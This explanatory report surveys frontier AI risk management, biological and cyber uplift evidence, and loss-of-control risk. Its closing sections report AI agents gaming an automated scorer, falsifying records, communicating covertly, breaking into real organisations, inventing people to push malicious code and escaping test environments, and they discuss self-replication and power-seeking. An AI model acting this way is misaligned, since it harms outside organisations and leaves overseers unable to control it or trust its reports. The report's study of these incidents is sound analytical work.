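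*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. Companies should first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to choose their capability thresholds. For now, they should base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are too unreliable. Koessler and her colleagues thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate people to decide what risk the public should bear.

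In the hospital example, suppose a regulator will let AI double the expected damage, from $15 million a year to $30 million. If AI helps only with the malware step and the number of attempts stays at 20, a model reaches the capability threshold when it raises the chance of success at that step to 0.8. Testers can't stage real attacks on hospitals, so they need a substitute measure. Suppose a trial finds that people reach 0.8 when they use models that solve 60% of a set of malware problems. The threshold for the test is then 60%, or 45% with a safety margin of 15 percentage points.

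Each of these translations depends on facts outside the model. If the groups start making 30 attempts a year instead of 20, damage doubles once success at the malware step reaches 0.53, and the old test score is too high a threshold. Capability thresholds should therefore be published with the threat models behind them, so that others can see when the assumptions no longer hold, but most are published without them.

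Legislation has not filled this gap. California's SB 53 addresses events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for them, so developers still have to decide what probability is acceptable.

### How companies define their levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to Jackson and colleagues' comparison of company policies, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

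For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High and Critical levels resemble Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. High and CB-1 both concern models that would help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Critical and CB-2 both concern models that would help more expert actors with new and more dangerous weapons. OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, while Anthropic's definitions focus on whom the model helps and how destructive the result could be.

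Such definitions are recognisable as threat models because they identify an actor and a harm, but they rarely specify how much help is too much. OpenAI's High level for biology requires "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic's levels require a model to help "significantly". Two evaluators could agree that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 6% but disagree about whether that meets the threshold, since the chance has tripled but the novice will still very likely fail. Magic, a small AI developer, was more precise. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it lets an expert attacker find new software flaws or break into critical infrastructure at least ten times more cheaply.

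*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could correct much of the weakness without waiting for the science to mature.

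The scores need some caution because SaferAI used a framework that its own researchers had helped to develop, and which favours the kind of explicit risk estimate that SaferAI produces. The assessors also looked at what companies had promised, which may differ from what they do. Vague wording still matters in practice, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and it is hard to show that a developer has violated a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

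### What the EU Code requires

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to build scenarios for each systemic risk, model how the harm would come about, and estimate its probability and severity. They must use methods that are at least "state of the art", though Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which methods qualify. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number.

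The Code is stricter about thresholds. Risk tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories must allow a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail. They also promise to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says the main benefit is timing, since a company has to decide what is unacceptable before it has a finished product to sell. But each company writes its own criteria, and Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial edition of the text, shows that signatories need only develop an "appropriate" number of scenarios. A company with a lenient definition of acceptable risk could follow the procedure and still release a dangerous model.

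### When a competitor goes first

Several companies judge a model partly by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. This is sensible up to a point, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and each counts the earlier models as existing risk, total risk can rise by up to 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) without anyone breaking a 10% limit. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

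A marginal-risk clause in a safety framework lets a developer advance its capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. On 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office told signatories of the Code to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). This guidance leaves open who decides whether a rival's system is unsafe, and the developer that wants to use the clause is a poor judge of that.

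Anthropic had already moved in the other direction. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it once promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new policy, Anthropic relies more on publishing its safety plans and regular risk reports, such as the August 2026 report that METR reviewed.

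Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, and a promise that a company would break under pressure isn't worth much. But after the change, the same test result could lead to a pause or not, depending on how well Anthropic's rivals are doing. The old pledge also gave competitors some reason to expect that Anthropic would stop if they did. A conditional pledge could work better than either the old pledge or its replacement if several developers agreed to pause together and outsiders could check that they had paused.

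### Do the numbers help?

If a numerical prediction is wrong, others can show it. If a developer predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and damage stays flat, the threat model behind the prediction needs revising, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm could fit almost any outcome. Numbers also help people find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous may find that they agree on four steps of an attack and differ only about how quickly hospitals notice an intruder, which someone could measure.

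The main objection is that a precise answer can come from guesses. If each of the five success rates in the hospital example is off by a factor of 1.5, and all the errors go the same way, the true figure could be anywhere from one successful attack in 25 years to more than two a year. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving the total typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Adding more detail can increase the error, since each new step needs another guess. An official who sees only "0.3 attacks a year" would not know how uncertain that estimate is, and a company could adjust a few doubtful inputs until its estimate fell below the threshold.

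Some conclusions are less fragile than others. Under the same assumptions, a defence that halves every group's success rate at one step halves the total, whatever the other four rates are. These estimates are already useful for choosing between defences and deciding what to test next, but they are much too uncertain to justify releasing a model because its expected damage is 5% below a limit. Using words such as "moderate" instead of numbers hides the same guesses and makes them harder to challenge.

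The *Reactor Safety Study* had a similar weakness. In 1978, a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary the following year. The reviewers still thought the method was sound, and in 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using it more widely. By then the Commission had two more decades of records from reactors whose designs had barely changed, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

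## How much does AI help biological and cyber attackers?

AI already helps people break into computer networks, in both tests and real attacks. Whether it helps an untrained person make a dangerous virus is much less certain. The only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit, but it used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Developers have added safeguards in both areas, mostly as a precaution in biology, and in cybersecurity because of capabilities their models had demonstrated.

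### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

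The participants had to work out the methods without instruction and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

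| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

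Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than those without it, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

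### What the null result leaves open

If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the first interval is consistent with a success rate with AI of anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. A tenfold uplift is therefore very unlikely for novices like these using mid-2025 models, but the interval doesn't rule out a doubling.

The trial's tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the specialists and superforecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

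An uplift of that size could matter a great deal. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of success. If AI doubles each person's chance, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year rises from 9.5% to 18%.

The trial gave no sign that small gains compound across tasks. An uplift of 1.42 on each of three tasks would compound to 2.9, but the same statistical model estimated the uplift for the whole sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

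Unlike a real attacker, the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But a real attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work and recruit someone with experience.

### From good answers to working experiments

AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had results from experts with only the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

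One explanation for the difference between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone perform the techniques. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better text from a chatbot won't help much.

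Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent mistakes, such as recommending the wrong materials. An expert might have caught these mistakes, but a novice has little basis for doing so. Models from 2026 did better, so if bad advice was the main barrier, the trial understates how much current models could help the same people.

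SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that did that analysis with the research institute RAND, also doubts that inexperience offers much protection. Its paper *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that some biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But 93% of that group failed to complete the full sequence, so some barrier remained, whether skill, knowledge or time.

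Users may also fail to use a model's full abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, though, participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Asking more questions may not help people who can't tell which answers are wrong.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the main evidence about them comes from computer-based tests. In November, OpenAI released a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*). Older benchmarks often use images chosen for scientific papers, which are clearer than the results of everyday experiments. The new benchmark is more realistic, but it can't measure whether a novice would carry out the next experiment correctly.

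### How developers judge biological risk

Developers' judgements cover newer models and more capable attackers than the trial did. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the CB-2 threshold for new and more dangerous weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a model might be of little use to a beginner and still save months of work for an expert team, which already has the practical skills and can recognise a wrong answer.

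It is hard to tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The baseline alone can change how dangerous a model appears. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10% of the time with the internet alone, 20% with last year's model and 24% with a new one. A company would report a 2.4-fold uplift if it compared the new model with the internet alone, but a 1.2-fold uplift if it compared it with last year's model.

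GovAI also found that developers focus on the version of a model that ordinary customers use. They pay less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which may give approved scientists a version with fewer restrictions. GovAI's nine recommendations include testing these less restricted versions, reporting uplift in a standard format, and stating in advance what the company will do when a model reaches each capability threshold. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the EU's AI Office or a revised Code of Practice.

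Specialised biological models are also part of the problem. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute trained models on DNA and used them to design viruses that infect bacteria but can't infect people. Of the 285 designs they made and tested, 16 worked, and some of those reproduced faster than the natural virus, according to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*. This is evidence of what skilled scientists can do in a well-equipped laboratory, but little evidence of what novices could do. It also weakens the case for relying on training compute to find dangerous models, because a fairly small model can be very capable in a narrow area of biology.

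### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to test whether AI models can carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the company's computers to taking them over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

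AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished 3. With only 10 attempts each, the higher score alone doesn't prove that the newer version was better, because the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% after 3 successes and 26% to 88% after 6. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

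AISI also measures time horizons on shorter cyber tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

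Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI couldn't tell by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text each model could generate.

The simulated networks are easier targets than most companies. They have no security staff watching for intruders and no software to block an attack, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The tests also start after the attacker has gained access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

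A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model finishes 60% of attacks on an undefended network, and defenders have an independent 5% chance of stopping it at each of the 32 steps. Its success rate falls to

0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12

If defenders have a 1% chance of stopping the attack at each step, the attack succeeds 43% of the time. Nobody has published a good measurement of this chance for current models. AISI is building networks with active monitoring and real-time response to measure it.

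The government advises organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. These measures are worth taking whether or not the attacker uses AI, so the government could recommend them without waiting for the tests on defended networks.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, as a precaution. On 1 September that year, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the higher level, Critical, and limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Because the first step was precautionary, the dates are a better guide to how quickly OpenAI's concern grew than to how quickly its models improved.

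### Attacks on real networks

Criminals and governments have already used AI against real targets. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent searched for weak points, broke into networks, stole data and wrote ransom demands of up to $500,000.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used AI to spy on technology companies and government agencies. By Anthropic's account, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If the group was limited by human time, it could have run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff. The gain would be smaller if the group was short of something else, such as worthwhile targets.

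These two cases show that AI can be effective in attacks on live systems, so the danger is not limited to simulations. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being asked, shows the same. It is unclear how much AI helped in the two cases, and nobody knows how many of the 17 organisations the criminal could have extorted without it. The cases are also a poor basis for estimating how common AI-assisted attacks are. Jackson and colleagues take both accounts from Anthropic, which can see only what people do with its own models, and attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers are much harder to observe.

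### When attackers and defenders both improve

AI that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers, who want to exploit them, and defenders, who want to fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when both sides put more effort into a conflict, this can help attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model of software, a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random and defenders find D, and neither side's discoveries affect the other's. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders haven't found it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

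A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders find the same number. When each side finds 10, they mostly find different ones, so attackers can use 9. When each finds 50, attackers can use 25. But when each finds 90, attackers can use only 9, because defenders have found nearly all of the flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw that defenders have found as closed. In practice someone has to write a fix, or patch, and users have to install it. If defenders fix only a fraction f of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the formula becomes A × (1 − fD/N). With 100 flaws, it gives these numbers of usable flaws:

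| Flaws each side finds | All fixed in time | Half fixed in time | One in seven fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 78.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 85.7 |

When attackers and defenders find flaws at the same rate, better tools eventually help defenders only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix fewer than half, every improvement helps attackers. How quickly defenders fix flaws can therefore matter more than how good the AI is.

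Other assumptions could change the result in either direction. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders who fix them promptly. The original model also leaves out new flaws, but programmers who use AI agents write far more code than before, and some of it will contain mistakes.

Finding software flaws has become much cheaper. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in October an unreleased OpenAI model searched the core of the Linux operating system and produced 948 working attacks for about $1.2 million, or $1,300 each. Each attack would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. A well-known hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for one such attack. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to Linux developers, but repairs can be slow to reach users. Developers fixed a different serious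 flaw in mid-October, but two major suppliers of Linux still hadn't passed on the fix by the end of the month.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected companies and other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in that software before attackers got similar models. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

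Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, about one in seven. Many of the reports were recent, and flaws are usually disclosed 90 days after they are reported, so the share was likely to rise. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

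The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. These figures understate progress, because they include findings of every severity, most of which weren't yet public, and, according to Anthropic, miss some fixes that maintainers don't announce. Even so, 217 is only 3% of the 7,349 public findings.

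About 1,654 of the reports were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but VulnCheck questions that figure. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 Glasswing flaws in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Defenders may have fixed the others first, or attackers may not have needed them.

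In the model above, a head start means that defenders' effort rises before attackers' does. Suppose attackers find 10 flaws, and defenders go from finding 10 to finding 50. If defenders fix every flaw they find, the number of usable flaws falls from 9 to 5. If they fix one in seven, it falls only from 9.9 to 9.3. Restricted access therefore helps a company like Mozilla, which repairs its own code, much more than a project with a few overworked volunteers.

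The head start may also have been short. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and complains that Anthropic expects people to trust claims without the details needed to check them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 did as well on the 32-step attack as the first version of Mythos Preview, though not as well as the newer one.

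The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic has since extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic also plans to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). That would address the bottleneck, since giving more people the model without funding more repairs would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

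### Why biology may be different

Some writers expect defence to keep up in biology too, for instance because AI that can help design a pathogen could also help design a vaccine. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that new technology has seldom shifted the balance for long, and part of its evidence is that death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. A weapon can make attack much easier and still kill few people if its owners are deterred from using it. Deterrence offers less protection against a small group that wants mass casualties.

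Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later research, but their reasoning suggests why their result for software may not apply there. Defenders win in the long run if they can eventually cover every route of attack and full coverage makes a route nearly useless. A software patch comes close to this because it closes the flaw for everyone who installs it and costs almost nothing to copy. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, and it may not prevent every infection. Defenders also can't prepare a vaccine for every pathogen someone might design, so more investment by both sides could favour attackers for much longer.

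A biological attacker has to do physical work, which gives defenders chances to intervene that they don't have against someone copying software. Clean indoor air and good masks protect against many airborne diseases, so defenders don't have to predict the pathogen. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND recommends several layers of protection because no single safeguard is enough: restricted access to AI models, screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

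Governments have begun to act without proof that AI helps novices in the laboratory. The UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will study how to stop misuse. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them qualified praise, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Governments don't need to know how much AI helps attackers to control DNA orders, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the buyer got help from a chatbot, a specialised model or a textbook.

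## What is known about the risk of losing control of AI systems?

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions, and some broke into the systems of real organisations. In the best-documented cases, people stopped the agents once they noticed, so control failed for hours or days rather than permanently. Researchers don't know whether such behaviour will become rarer as developers improve their tests and training, or more common as systems become more capable.

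### Three conditions

People can lose control of an AI system only if it is able to act outside its limits, it tends to do so, and its environment allows it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents loss of control. For example, a system that is good at hacking and often ignores instructions can do little on a computer with no network connection, and a system that reliably stays within its instructions may be safe even with open internet access.

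A capable AI system may be able to escape the environment meant to contain it. In September 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its closed research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, but a better model may find others, so an environment that contained earlier models may not contain later ones.

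The strongest evidence concerns what AI systems are able to do. AISI's earlier simulated networks had almost no defences, but its newest one, Zero Energy, has many of the protections of a well-run company. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of this network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 and the typical time at 15 hours. But no security staff were watching the network, and a competent team might have caught the models. A configuration mistake also gave them an easier start than AISI had intended.

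A system that copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be especially hard to stop, because people would have to find every copy. It would need its own weights, which it would have to steal unless they were already public, as well as computers to run them on, money to pay for those computers, and a way to keep the copies running. On RepliBench, AISI's 2025 benchmark of these skills, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. In December 2025 AISI concluded that models were gaining some of the necessary skills but would probably fail in real conditions, according to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so that conclusion may be out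 of date. The largest models still need racks of specialised chips, which makes a stolen copy expensive to run and fairly easy to notice.

### Carlsmith's argument

The ability to escape matters much more if a system would use it to gain power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in detail that this could happen. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a system with a slightly wrong goal may try to secure them and resist correction, even if nobody trained it to seek power.

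Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
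| 3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

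Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5% in 2021. He raised his estimate to more than 10% the following year.

Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the product. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Carlsmith warns that he is assigning subjective probabilities to loosely defined claims in a multi-step argument.

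Critics also argue that this method tends to produce low estimates. People rarely give any step a probability above 90%, so almost any event looks unlikely once they divide it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one. If premises 1 to 4 hold, developers have already put dangerous systems into use and failed to prevent enormous damage, so they may be worse than average at stopping what comes next. But such a disaster might also frighten governments into acting.

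The result also depends on the framing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the default could list six things that must go right. If each has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, humanity has a 26% chance of survival. The arithmetic is correct for both this list and Carlsmith's, so choosing between them requires evidence about how AI systems behave. Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse, which was outside its scope.

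The argument is still useful for finding the premises that matter most. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain but accepts Carlsmith's other figures gets a total of about 10%. Changing premise 3 from 40% to 10% then lowers the total to 2.5%, while changing it to 90% raises the total to 22%. Informed people disagree more about premise 3 than about almost any other question in AI governance.

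### What agents did in 2026

In December 2025, the British government reported that no model in the AI Security Institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). In July 2026, OpenAI gave many agents a cybersecurity benchmark to complete, each in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

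METR concluded that the agents broke into another company's systems mainly to find information about the automated scorer, which they were trying to trick, and much less to find the answers to their tasks. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the result the scorer required, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

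They did so even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified small parts of those records, apparently to test a way of fooling the scorer. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of METR's report shows that at least one agent refused to join the attack and called it malicious. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the attack began.

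Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

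Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor estimate of how often either model would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

AISI then looked for similar behaviour in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

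Some incidents happened outside cybersecurity tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond what people had asked of them. One group of agents posted already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

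### Faulty tests or a growing tendency?

One explanation for these incidents is that people built bad tests. Developers train models to complete tasks, and the testers gave the models impossible ones, switched off the filters that normally block attacks and, in AISI's case, deliberately connected them to the internet. OpenAI points out that AISI hadn't given the agents explicit rules for using that connection. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this position attacked real targets. According to METR, the agents were pursuing a score and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, which also fits this explanation.

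The other explanation is that the incidents are early signs of a tendency that grows as models become more capable. AISI found that agents sometimes acted outside their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In the simulation, newer models did so more often. Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly which systems were in scope.

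The two explanations predict different things:

| What to watch | If faulty tests are to blame | If the tendency grows with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks with clear limits | violations almost disappear | violations continue |
| Newer models in the same test | no more attempts than before | more attempts |
| Ordinary use | incidents stay rare | incidents increase as agents get more freedom |
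| After training against one kind of violation | the problem is largely solved | new kinds appear |

In the test that OpenAI built after the breach, GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's simulation showed the opposite trend. The security company Socket complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less favourable independent findings. OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid one kind of violation without removing the wider tendency. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's test, or treated AISI's simulation as a game with nothing at stake.

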